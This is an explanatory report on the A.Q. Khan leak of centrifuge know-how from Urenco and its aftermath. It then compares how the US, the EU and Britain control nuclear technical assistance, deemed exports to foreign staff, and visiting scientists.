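FDO seems to have kept helping Khan. Its former lawyer recalled that the company had sent parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly on holiday there. *WOB*, by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, lists Dutch files that include a letter of recommendation from FDO for Khan and a summary of the company's deals with Pakistan. Because FDO was doing business with Pakistan, it had little incentive to ask what its former employee wanted the goods for.

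### Veerman's warnings

Veerman's first warnings were anonymous telephone calls to FDO's parent company. In 1975 he told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague, and he called again when he saw no sign of action. The ministry's lawyers could not establish whether he had named Khan. In 1976, in his supervisor's car, he expressed surprise that a foreign colleague had access to secret information, but he spoke only in general terms because he knew the supervisor and Khan got on well.

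By September 1976 it was clear that Khan was not coming back, and the parent company invited Veerman to a meeting with its management. An officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, attended. This time Veerman gave details, describing the drawings, a later conversation at Khan's house in which the people present seemed to expect centrifuge information from him, and repeated offers of a free ticket to Pakistan.

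Accounts differ on when Veerman first reported his suspicions. In 1980 he told the police that he had informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but a 1979 government inquiry dated his report to September 1976, about nine months after Khan had left. The anonymous calls may explain part of the difference. A vague call to a secretary is easy to ignore, so it is uncertain whether a better response to Veerman would have stopped Khan in time. But the company gave employees no safe way to report a well-liked colleague, which is probably why the early warnings were so vague.

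After September 1976, neither the company nor the BVD could claim ignorance. In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of secret items, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to the BVD's record of a later interview, a director repeatedly asked Veerman to hand over the letter, told him it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, and suggested burning it. Veerman refused to give it up. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. The BVD's files contain no further interview with him until July 1979, when he handed over Khan's letters.

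Veerman spent decades trying to clear his name. In 1986 the National Ombudsman found that his dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the BVD, and that the service had not acted improperly. On 7 July 2020, however, the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority found that Veerman's report had probably led to the change in his duties and then to his dismissal, according to a set of parliamentary questions and answers (Van Raak and Ollongren, 2020, *Vragen van het lid Van Raak*). This finding concerned his employer, as the authority had no power to judge the government's conduct.

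Veerman also accused the BVD of intimidating him in about thirty interviews. The ministry's lawyers found records of three interviews and no sign of intimidation, and the minister rejected the complaint in Ministerie van BZK's *Beslissing op klacht*. Veerman had died in February 2021. In Tweede Kamer's *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie* (2022), a letter to parliament, the minister expressed deep regret that he had waited so long for recognition but offered no compensation. She conceded that much could no longer be investigated after forty years. Any record of his questioning as a witness in 1983 would have been in the missing criminal file, so the finding that the state did nothing wrong rests on incomplete evidence. The authority now holds a lecture in his name, and Kramer's *Veermanlezing* (2024) was the second.

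### Four years without telling the partners

The Treaty of Almelo required the Dutch to report an apparent security breach to the joint committee, but they reported neither the breach nor Khan's departure until long afterwards. The British government asked for a full account only in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press. The Dutch gave an interim report that June and a confidential final one in October. Lamont told parliament that Britain had repeatedly asked why it had not been informed and had received no satisfactory explanation.

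Dalyell guessed that the Dutch had kept quiet out of embarrassment, because nuclear policy could bring down a government in The Hague. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, was more cautious. She said in a written answer in Hansard (1980) that the inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials had understood the importance of Khan's activities.

The Dutch silence may have made Pakistan's purchasing easier. Dalyell argued that if British officials had known about Khan, they would have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters, electrical devices that can power centrifuge motors. Britain began to require licences for inverters suitable for centrifuges in November 1978, more than two years after Veerman had spoken to the BVD. It did so before the Dutch had told it anything, but an earlier warning might have closed this route sooner.

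### What the Dutch inquiry concluded

A working group from several Dutch ministries finished a secret report on the Khan case in October 1979. The government sent an edited version to parliament on 29 February 1980, as Hansard (1980) notes. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the main finding. The working group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or passed them to a foreign power. But it considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him and had thereby saved "considerable" time in setting up a pilot plant.

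Both halves of this finding can be true, because a person can take away a great deal of information without leaving proof of having stolen a document, especially one they translated. The cautious wording also suited a government that had failed to report the leak.

The public version omitted Khan's metallurgical research for the 4-M, a newer and highly secret Dutch centrifuge. Officials had recorded his access to the centrifuge in July 1979, but parliament learned of this only in January 2005, when the radio programme Argos obtained the secret report. A year earlier the foreign minister, Ben Bot, had told parliament that there was nothing to add to the 1980 version, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005).

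The government then released the 1979 report itself (openresearch.amsterdam, *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*), but blacked out the names of companies. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, then the minister of economic affairs, explained in *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Economische Zaken* (2005) that identifying the makers of certain parts could help a weapons programme.

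Ministers disagreed on whether Khan had taken drawings. Bot wrote in 2004 that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen the blueprints. Brinkhorst told parliament in January 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. A member pointed out that inspectors in Iran had found blueprints said to match the Dutch ones. Brinkhorst replied that nothing since 1979 had indicated that Khan had taken any. Bot's view is more convincing, given the machines in Iran and Libya and Veerman's account of drawings in Khan's house.

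### Dutch or German plans

The machines might also show which documents had leaked. A February 2004 IAEA report on Libya treated Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, as the same machine as the German G-1. *Nuclear Fuel*, a specialist newsletter, disputed this in January 2005, quoting a senior official involved in the investigations in both Iran and Libya who saw no connection with the G-1 and thought the machine's "finger prints" were Dutch. The newsletter also found similarities between the P-1 and the 4-M.

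Slijper takes an intermediate position. He thinks Pakistan based the P-1 largely on two other Dutch designs, possibly with elements of the 4-M. He thinks it based the P-1's faster successor, the P-2, on the German G-2, whose design documents Khan had translated. The case for a Dutch origin depends heavily on one unnamed official, but that official had worked on both investigations.

If the P-1 was German, the two weeks at Almelo could explain most of the leak, and a ban on foreign translators might have prevented it. If it was Dutch, the likely source was Khan's ordinary work in Amsterdam and the drawings at his house, and Urenco would have lost its designs even if UCN had never sent for him. Khan's friend Henk Slebos may also have contributed. According to Slijper, Slebos worked for another Urenco subcontractor and also took part in research on the 4-M.

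### The overturned conviction and the CIA

Dutch prosecutors opened a case against Khan in 1981. *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), a report by the state archives inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie), describes the charge as taking secret data. According to Stop Wapenhandel, the case was based on two letters in which Khan had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. On 14 November 1983, an Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison.

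On 28 March 1985 the appeal court overturned Khan's conviction without examining whether he was guilty. It declared the original summons void because prosecutors had sent it to an address where he was not living. The prosecutors dropped the case that August. Donner later defended their decision, saying that Pakistan would not extradite Khan and that a second summons might also go to the wrong address. A member of parliament objected that Khan had since visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission.

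Two of the judges asked to see the file in January 2004, but the archivist could not find it. He first told them that someone had borrowed it about ten years earlier and never returned it, but a month later he assumed that the archive had destroyed it under its normal rules. The inspectorate could not determine what had happened because the records of loans and destruction were too poor. It had often found similar problems in other archives.

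The missing file encouraged suspicions that the United States had protected Khan. The *New York Times* claimed in December 2004 that the CIA had stopped the Dutch from arresting him, once in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s. In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who had been minister of economic affairs in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him, as Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* reported.

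Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was speaking thirty years later, and the reported dates do not agree. Donner said that his ministry's files contained no sign of American influence. He added that a criminal file would be the last place to look for it, so the loss of that file is little evidence either way. If Lubbers was right, an American request not to arrest Khan might help explain why Khan could keep visiting the Netherlands and buying equipment there, but it would not explain why UCN had given him the German documents in 1974.

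### What Pakistan gained, and what it still needed

Pakistan began buying parts for an enrichment programme in August 1975, before Khan had left Amsterdam. By February 1980, according to the Dutch government, it was setting up a pilot plant. Pakistan seems to have moved at least as fast as Union Carbide had predicted in 1964 for countries such as India or Brazil, though the pilot plant was still under construction. Nobody can say how long Pakistan would have taken without Khan. The date of its nuclear tests, May 1998, is a poor guide to its progress, because Pakistan held them in response to Indian tests a few weeks earlier.

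The designs saved Pakistan from repeating much of Urenco's research, but its industry could not make many of the parts. Dalyell thought that Khan's knowledge of where to buy them might have been the most important thing he took. A list of Urenco's suppliers spared Pakistan the search for firms that could make parts to the necessary standard. Brinkhorst compared the secret Dutch report's information about suppliers and components to a shopping list.

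One supplier, the Dutch firm Van Doorne Transmissie, delivered some 6,000 steel tubes from 1976 onwards for an order that came through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn. US Embassy The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980), a diplomatic cable, reports that the firm continued deliveries despite oral and written warnings from the Dutch government. The firm's manager called the tubes "very common" and said there had been no secret about them. A Dutch official admitted that steel tubing did not generally need an export licence. Customs returned a consignment of about 300 tubes in September 1979. For electrical equipment, Pakistan allegedly used a dummy company in Wales to buy from a manufacturer in Swindon.

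Slebos, who had studied with Khan in Delft, became one of his main suppliers. Urenco's managers had complained three times about Slebos's curiosity, and according to his boss, Nico Zondag, their firm dismissed him for it in 1976. The BVD considered investigating Slebos but decided it was not worthwhile. Zondag later saw him with a suitcase of centrifuge drawings before a trip to Pakistan and warned UCN's security staff, who seemed unimpressed and, as Zondag remembered it, suggested that he go along and grab the suitcase. Zondag gave this account many years later, but it closely resembles what happened to Veerman.

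Pakistan also lacked skill. When Slebos first visited Khan there in late 1976, he found that "problems came up", and he drew on his experience as a metallurgist repairing ships to help. The following year Khan was still asking Veerman for photographs, and prosecutors later used as evidence his requests to a former colleague for details of parts. Khan had translated the German plans and worked on a Dutch machine, but he still needed his old colleagues' help a year and a half after leaving. This is further evidence that documents alone were not enough, though Khan could fill the gaps by letter. Boer, vd Keur and colleagues (2004), in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, conclude that some of his former teachers and colleagues helped him deliberately and others without realising it.

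### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Once Pakistan had the designs and the suppliers, Khan could sell both. Slijper says Khan's foreign business expanded in the second half of the 1990s. In October 2003 the authorities seized the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya with five containers of enrichment equipment. Libya renounced its nuclear programme two months later. In February 2004 Khan confessed to transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and President Musharraf pardoned him. According to press reports cited in Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, Khan said he wanted to help other Muslim countries defend themselves, though he had also reportedly made millions of dollars.

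*The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes Khan as the starting point of the network, but it is unclear how far he acted alone. Slijper suspects that Pakistani governments may have silently agreed to his dealings, and thinks a trial would have embarrassed powerful people in Pakistan and abroad. Iran received versions of both the P-1 and the P-2, so it had designs derived from both Dutch and German work. Iraq, which Khan had also offered to help, got its centrifuge expertise from German specialists instead.

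The customers could start with a machine that Pakistan had already built and with established suppliers, some of them European. Later the network also kept drawings as digital files, which are even easier to copy. Over about thirty years, one leak from Urenco spread to three more countries, and the Dutch could not undo it.

Urenco was slow to acknowledge this. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that after Pakistan's 1998 tests, a spokesman at Almelo said that, as far as the company knew, Khan had never obtained any information. In January 2004, Bot and Brinkhorst admitted that the equipment found in Iran appeared to be Urenco technology from the 1970s.

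### What Urenco and the Dutch state changed

In June 1979 the joint committee told Urenco to review its security. That September it concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle and needed only detailed improvements. Its main change was to require the security authorities of all three countries to report regularly on whether companies were following the rules. This was a reasonable response, since Khan had got past security because the Dutch ignored the rule on fourth countries, and the other partners had no way of noticing. The governments kept the detailed improvements confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they were.

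The black-box terms that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 2011 would not have prevented this leak, because they keep designs from customers, and Khan worked inside the partnership that owned the designs.

Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that security at Urenco had greatly improved. He excused the earlier failure by saying that centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s and that nobody had seen it as a proliferation risk. But the Dutch had classified their centrifuge work in early 1961 because of that risk.

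The Dutch state concentrated on exports. In 1980 the economics ministry reprimanded the customs service for negligence over the steel tubes, and customs officers began to examine dual-use goods more closely. Brinkhorst could also cite a European regulation on dual-use exports, in force since 1994, and catch-all controls, which would now cover unlisted tubes for a known enrichment programme. Enforcement took longer. Prosecutors caught Slebos exporting illegally in 1983, but he escaped with a fine. In December 2005 a court convicted him of further illegal exports to Pakistan and sentenced him to a year in prison, eight months of it suspended. Both the length of his career and the sentence angered members of parliament.

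In the 2006 debate, Brinkhorst also answered a question from one member, Blom, about why the Netherlands did not simply ban passing on knowledge that could help make weapons of mass destruction. He rejected a ban because it would be hard to put into workable law and would also cover useful research on animal diseases, satellite rockets and protective clothing. He preferred to license particular transfers, and admitted that knowledge in people's heads was much harder to control than goods.

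## Licensing technical assistance to other countries

The United States has long licensed particular transfers of nuclear assistance instead of banning them all, the approach Brinkhorst recommended to the Dutch parliament. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, people subject to American jurisdiction need the Secretary of Energy's permission to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, even indirectly. Part 810, the Department of Energy's regulation on such help, gives much of it a standing permission called general authorization and requires only a report. The rest needs a specific authorization, which the Secretary grants case by case. Every reactor that burns uranium also makes some plutonium, so the regulation covers ordinary nuclear power too.

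### Which activities the regulation covers

An exporter first checks whether the activity is on the regulation's list, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in May 2025. The list includes converting and enriching uranium, making fuel, reprocessing, and developing, producing or using a reactor. For reactors, it covers the vessel and the parts attached to it, the equipment that controls the power level, and the components that hold the coolant flowing through the core. It excludes uranium mining, as well as turbines and other equipment that a coal-fired plant would also have.

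The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) explains the terms. "Use" covers the same six activities as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, but under the guidance any one of them is enough, so teaching a foreign operator to repair a coolant pump counts.

The guidance followed a 2015 revision of the regulation, the first thorough one since 1986. In *Nuclear Export Controls*, a study for the American nuclear industry's main association, Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus (2012) had complained that the department controlled any technical information merely related to key reactor components. The revised regulation adopted the suppliers' word "required", which narrows the controls on paper, but the word is as vague in the regulation as it is in the suppliers' guidelines.

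### Public information and research

Publicly available information and the results of fundamental research need no authorization. A marketing brochure counts as publicly available, but a document does not if only the seller can supply it and the buyer may not pass it on. Company-funded university research counts as fundamental if the university may publish the results, but not if the company may first remove what it wants to keep as a trade secret.

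The American exemption depends on whether researchers ordinarily publish that kind of work, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's depends on the work's purpose. An engineer at an American university who is trying to improve a coolant pump has a practical aim, but can still discuss the results with foreign colleagues if the university is free to publish them.

Advice based on public sources is harder to classify. In 1986 GAO's *Nuclear nonproliferation. DOE has insufficient control over nuclear technology exports* criticised the Department of Energy for letting firms send abroad, without review, reports that added new analysis to public information. Before 2015 the regulation's definition of public information expressly excluded explanation and interpretation of this kind. The current definition no longer states this exclusion but covers only information that is generally accessible, so a consultant's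 unpublished commentary on a published paper probably still needs authorization.

### The list of approved destinations

Until 2015 the regulation listed the countries for which even ordinary reactor technology needed a specific authorization. The list had 77 countries, including China, Russia and India, according to GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014). The revision replaced it with a list of approved destinations, so sending technology to a country that nobody has assessed now requires case-by-case permission.

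A country normally gets onto the list only if it has a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. An agreement is not always enough, since China and Russia both have one but are not on the list (Morgan Lewis, *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List*, 2026).

Three countries have joined recently. The Secretary of Energy approved the Philippines and Singapore on 4 September 2025, the year after their agreements came into force, and Thailand on 13 April 2026. Thailand's approval brought the total to 51, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026).

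These additions are part of a policy to promote exports. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the State Department to pursue at least 20 new cooperation agreements by January 2029, and the Energy Department to decide on complete applications within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Four Executive Orders Aim To Promote Nuclear Energy* (2025). More agreements should lead to more approved destinations, so officials would examine fewer transfers in advance. The risk is fairly modest for power reactors in countries that accept international inspection, but the government can no longer check the recipient before the technology leaves and has to rely on a report afterwards.

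### Reactor drawings for Thailand, then enrichment

Suppose an American reactor company wants to send a Thai utility unpublished drawings of a reactor vessel. At the start of 2026, it would have needed a specific authorization, which might have taken most of a year to get. Now it can send the drawings without one and report to the department within 30 days of starting. Companies with applications already pending could withdraw them.

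The change could have taken effect with the April decision or on 16 June 2026, when the department amended the printed list. For the Philippines and Singapore, the department had treated the Secretary's signature as sufficient, so the company could probably have relied on the April decision, though a cautious lawyer might have waited for the amendment.

General authorization still has conditions. The Thai utility must agree not to pass the drawings to a destination outside the list without the department's prior approval. The type of authorization required depends on where the technology will finally be used. If a Thai engineering firm ordered the drawings for a reactor in China, the department would treat the transfer as an export to China, and the American company would need a specific authorization.

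If the same company then offers the utility enrichment technology, it needs a specific authorization despite Thailand's new status. Technology for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and making plutonium fuel requires one for every foreign country, including Britain and Japan. For enrichment, the conditions closely follow the suppliers' black-box rule. The Thai government would have to give written assurances, and the company would have to show in its application how it would withhold the enabling technology.

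### The application and the review

An application is a letter that identifies the applicant and any foreign owners, the recipient and the plant, and describes the technology and its approximate value. It must also explain how much the technology would add to what the country can already do, and whether another supplier could provide it. Small firms told the Department of Energy that their first application took up to 40 hours of legal help, according to the department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025).

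Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs Part 810, analyse the request with help from the national laboratories. They then send it to the State Department, which must agree, and to the Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which only have to be consulted. The Secretary of Energy then personally decides whether the transfer would be "inimical to the interest of the United States". Under the regulation, the Secretary must consider the country's non-proliferation record and safeguards, as well as American economic interests and competitiveness.

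The State Department normally agrees to an authorization only after the foreign government promises peaceful use and no re-export without American consent. In April 2009 officials circulated an application for permission to send a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research. The Chinese assurance took so long that the State Department agreed only in January 2011. In 2010 the department negotiated a standard text with the United Arab Emirates to avoid negotiating each assurance separately. The Emirates received 23 of the 89 authorizations that GAO examined for 2008 to 2013.

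The department denied no applications in those six years. The review may have been lenient, or exporters may not have proposed transfers they expected the department to refuse. Delay did deter some exporters. One company's Chinese clients advised it not to bid if the bid would need a specific authorization.

### Reports and penalties

An exporter with a specific authorization must report within 30 days of starting the work and again within 30 days of finishing. The Secretary's letter usually also requires regular progress reports and approval for any new recipient. In fiscal 2020 officials reviewed 568 reports on generally authorized activities and 60 on specifically authorized ones, according to the Department of Energy (2021).

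Someone who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation. Since 2023 the regulation has also provided for civil penalties, which do not require proof of wilful conduct. The maximum in May 2025 was $127,973 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. The department considers whether the violator reported the violation voluntarily.

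Enforcement used to be much weaker. Between 2008 and 2013, exporters voluntarily disclosed at least eleven violations, and officials responded by talking to the companies. Officials had never revoked an authorization for a violation or referred a violation to prosecutors.

### The prosecution of Allen Ho

Allen Ho, a Taiwan-born American engineer, worked for seven years at the reactor company Westinghouse before setting up a consulting firm at his home in Delaware. Prosecutors alleged that from 1997 he recruited American experts for China General Nuclear, a state-owned power company, and arranged their travel and pay. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer, China General Nuclear Power Company and Energy Technology International* summarises the indictment, which mentions work on a small reactor, a new type of fuel assembly, detectors inside the reactor core and computer codes.

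Many of the experts were retired Westinghouse engineers. Some told the FBI they had seen nothing wrong with the work, because Westinghouse itself had sold China four reactors and much of the technology behind them. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Nuclear secrets* (2016) describes one who tried to recreate from memory the presentations he had given at Westinghouse, and another who said he had only passed on public information he found with Google, which the Chinese government blocked. The search results alone would have been exempt, but he also advised the company on testing fuel hardware.

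Ho knew about Part 810. In 2013 he sent the Energy Department two letters about his work. One described it as computer support, and within two months the department replied that this needed no special permission. The other was closer to what the consultants were doing. Officials asked for more information, Ho answered, and they asked again. They never approved the work, but he kept sending consultants to China. By 2014 he was telling one of them that direct payments would leave a paper trail, and asking for relatives who could receive the money instead.

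Ching Ning Guey, one of the experts, exposed the scheme. He was a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, and admitted to its inspector general that he had supplied information to the Chinese. The company then contacted the FBI (King's College London, *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case for supporting China's nuclear energy*, 2017). Prosecutors said Guey had been warned before a trip to China not to share restricted information (VOA News, *US Discloses Senior Official Sold Nuclear Secrets to China*). He pleaded guilty in 2015 and cooperated.

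The FBI arrested Ho in April 2016. He and Guey were the first people charged under this part of the Atomic Energy Act. Ho's lawyer argued that the government was punishing Ho for ordinary consulting work. Ho originally faced a possible life sentence. In January 2017 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to assist nuclear production abroad without authorization, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other count. A judge sentenced him on 31 August to 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine (Department of Justice, 2017).

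This was a weak non-proliferation case. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and did not need advice on power reactors to make plutonium for them. An FBI agent told Ho that whatever helped Chinese industry also helped its military, but much of the questioning concerned Westinghouse's commercial interests. But the prosecution established that giving paid advice can be a crime even if the adviser hands over no secret document. It also exposed a weakness in the licensing process, because the department had a fairly accurate description of the work in 2013 and neither approved nor refused it.

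### How long a decision takes

Slow decisions were the exporters' main complaint, and GAO's figures for 2008 to 2013 supported it:

| Stage of review | Target | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's first analysis | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days |
| Other agencies | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days |
| Final review and Secretary's decision | None | 125 days | 921 days |

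Some delays were deliberate. After Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, officials suspended an application to send nuclear fuel specifications to Russia and did not resume work on it until 2010.

The department later claimed to have cut processing times by nearly half since 2016. It reported an average of eight months in fiscal 2018 and nine in each of the next two years. The 2019 average would have been six months without three applications for China that had been on hold, according to the Department of Energy (2020), so processing may have slowed in 2020.

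The improvement is also hard to judge because GAO counted from the date on the application, while the department's 2020 figure starts only once it has all the information it needs. The mix of applications may also have changed. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020) notes that a larger share of requests to employ foreigners in the United States could by itself lower the average. These requests need no assurance from a foreign government, and in GAO's sample the other agencies took a median of 46 days on them, compared with 126 for other exports.

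American exporters say their competitors wait less. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Export Control Reform*, equivalent decisions take five weeks to three months in other leading supplier countries. The institute lobbies for the industry, but differences in licensing systems could explain the shorter waits. Glasgow and colleagues found that most of the other countries they studied had a single licensing agency, and that Russia, Japan and South Korea had legal deadlines.

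The 30-day limit in the 2025 order applies only to the Energy Department's own work, not to the time the State Department and foreign governments take, so it would not have helped the Chinese university. It could still save months, because in GAO's figures the longest stage was the final one, which the Energy Department controlled.

### What the auditors criticised and what changed

GAO also found the regulation unclear. Companies could not tell how much unpublished design information they were allowed to give a potential customer during a sale, and the department told them to ask. Officials kept no complete record of the questions and answers, so they could not be sure they treated companies consistently. One company representative thought firms had a reason not to ask, since a firm that went ahead could later argue that the regulation did not forbid it.

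The department replied that unusual cases needed "creative solutions" and that it could not control how quickly foreign governments responded, but it accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations. GAO later reported that the department had set new targets in December 2015, begun to log questions through a dedicated e-mail address, and started visiting companies to check their compliance. The department's lawyers concluded that it had no power to impose civil penalties, and Congress granted that power in a 2018 defence act.

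In 2014 officials analysed fewer than one in ten reports in depth and had no method for choosing which. GAO recommended selecting them by risk, but the department eventually declined, on the grounds that general authorizations already reflect an assessment of risk. That assessment covers the destination but not the individual exporter. This gap matters more as the list of destinations grows, because the report is the only routine check on transfers to those countries.

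### The European approach

The European Union has different rules for transferring technology and providing technical assistance. Under its 2021 export-control regulation, a company needs a licence to send listed nuclear technology outside the Union, on paper or electronically. For technical assistance, which includes training and spoken advice, Article 8 requires a licence only if the authorities have told the provider that the listed items involved are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider who knows of such a purpose must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule also applies to Europeans working abroad and to assistance given to foreigners visiting the Union. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items.

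A retired European engineer who advised a Chinese power company in person, from memory, would therefore probably not need a licence unless there was a link to weapons or the military. An American needs permission to give the same advice even if its purpose is entirely civil. The European rule interferes less with legitimate consulting, but it depends on someone finding out the customer's real purpose in time, which neither Urenco's managers nor the Dutch security service did in Khan's case.

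## Screening foreign staff, students and visiting scientists

A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges in Amsterdam, so rules on assistance to other countries would have done little to stop him. A government can deal with such cases by making employers get permission before they show a foreigner controlled technology, as the United States does. It can also check people before they enter the country, as Britain does. Official reviews of the American rule between 2004 and 2011 found that few employers applied for licences and that the government hardly checked those that did.

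### What counts as a release

Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies this rule to dual-use technology, such as technology for precision machine tools. The Department of Energy applies its own version, under Part 810, to reactor and enrichment technology.

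Under BIS's *Part 734*, as it stood in April 2026, a company can release technology in conversation, in writing or by letting someone inspect an item. An inspection counts only if it reveals controlled technology. Using a password to open controlled files for a foreigner requires the same permission as exporting them. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, adds examples such as demonstrating equipment or training a visitor to use it.

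Hiring a foreigner is not in itself a deemed export. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a nuclear power company that hires a foreigner to work on transmission lines. Part 810 does not cover transmission, but it applies if the job also gives access to reactor design information. A foreigner of any citizenship can take a public tour of a reactor if it shows only what any member of the public could see.

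Like Part 810, the Commerce rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. They also exempt anything taught in a course listed in a university's catalogue. Most of what foreign students learn is therefore outside the rules. But the research exemption covers only results, so a student who can freely discuss an experiment's findings may still need a licence to learn how to maintain the controlled machine that produced them.

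### Whose nationality counts

Both departments exempt American citizens, permanent residents (holders of a "green card") and people with asylum or refugee status. For everyone else, BIS looks only at the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while the Department of Energy considers every country where the person is a citizen or permanent resident. Roma, Stenger and colleagues (2016) write in *Energy Department Revises its Part 810 Guidance on Nuclear Export Controls* that someone who is both American and Iranian counts simply as American.

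Part 810 has a special provision for reactor workers from countries that are not on the department's list of approved destinations. Under eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, the text in force in June 2026, a company can give such workers reactor technology without applying for a specific authorization if they meet four conditions:

- a US employer lawfully employs them or has them under contract in the United States;
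- they sign a confidentiality agreement with that employer;
- they have permission to enter a plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without an escort;
- the employer reports their access to the Department of Energy.

This helps plants that bring in Mexican contractors during shutdowns, for example. It does not cover enrichment or reprocessing technology. Roma and colleagues noted that some plants might report any foreign contractor with unescorted access to be safe, even one whose work involves no controlled technology. The department would then receive reports that are of little use for tracking where reactor know-how is going.

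Before 2015, companies reported too few transfers. That year, the Department of Energy revised Part 810 to state explicitly that it covers transfers inside the United States, which the department had regulated for decades. Polonsky and Eskelsen, in *Department of Energy (DOE) Revises Regulations on Nuclear Technology Exports*, quote the department's admission that many companies might never have reported such transfers. The department asked those companies to report them by August 2015 but did not say whether it would punish them.

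The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons laboratories. Since 15 April 2025, it has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from non-public areas that support the weapons programme. The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress 30 days in advance that the visit serves national security and will reveal no secret information. The department can still admit permanent residents and international inspectors.

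### An engineer with two passports

Suppose an engineer born in Iran later became a French citizen and holds both nationalities. She comes to the United States on a work visa and joins a machine tool company. BIS treats her as French, so her employer needs a licence to share technology with her only if it would need one to send that technology to France. If she had been born French and later become an Iranian citizen, BIS would treat her as Iranian, even though her loyalties and knowledge might be the same.

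She then moves to a company that designs reactors. France is an approved destination under Part 810 and Iran is not. The Department of Energy considers both nationalities, decides such cases individually and tells employers to ask for advice. The company should not show her unpublished designs until the department replies. If the job involved enrichment, the company would need a specific authorization even if she were only French.

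Her position changes with her legal status:

| Her status | Commerce rules | Part 810, for reactor technology | Non-public areas of a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian and, more recently, French | Treated as French | Both nationalities count | Barred without a waiver |
| Has formally given up Iranian citizenship | Treated as French | Normally treated as French | Not barred by nationality |
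| Keeps both and has a green card | Exempt | Exempt | The department may admit her |

Once a foreign engineer has a green card, her employer no longer needs a license under either set of rules to share controlled technology with her, but the card does not change how likely she is to pass on what she learns.

### Checking people before they enter

Most governments do not require a license to share controlled technology with foreigners inside their borders. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee, a panel of business leaders, academics and former officials that reviewed the American rule for the Commerce Department, found that no other member of the international export-control groups had a similar rule. The others relied mainly on visas, intelligence and companies' own protection of their secrets. Stewart thinks the administrative burden is one reason governments have been reluctant to copy the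 American system.

Visa checks can be informal, as when a consular officer refers an application to specialists because it contains the word "nuclear". Britain has had a formal procedure, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), since 2007. Foreigners who want to do postgraduate work in certain scientific and engineering subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. In 2021 the government extended the requirement to visiting researchers. Citizens of the European Union and of several allies, including the United States and Japan, are exempt.

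Stewart called ATAS one of the most systematic schemes in any country, but noted in 2016 that it was mainly limited to certain postgraduate courses. It also cannot cover a foreign scientist who works with a British university from their own country. One of his case studies is about joint projects between British universities and Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which has worked on India's nuclear weapons.

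Checks at entry can also find only those links to a weapons programme that already exist. Another of Stewart's cases is an Iraqi scientist, nicknamed "Dr Germ" in the press, who studied in Britain and then worked on Iraq's biological weapons. If students have no such links when they apply, officials can judge only by nationality, subject and sponsor. Khan may have been such a case. A licence requirement at the workplace gives officials a second chance to check, when the foreigner is about to see something sensitive.

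### UN limits on training Iranians and North Koreans

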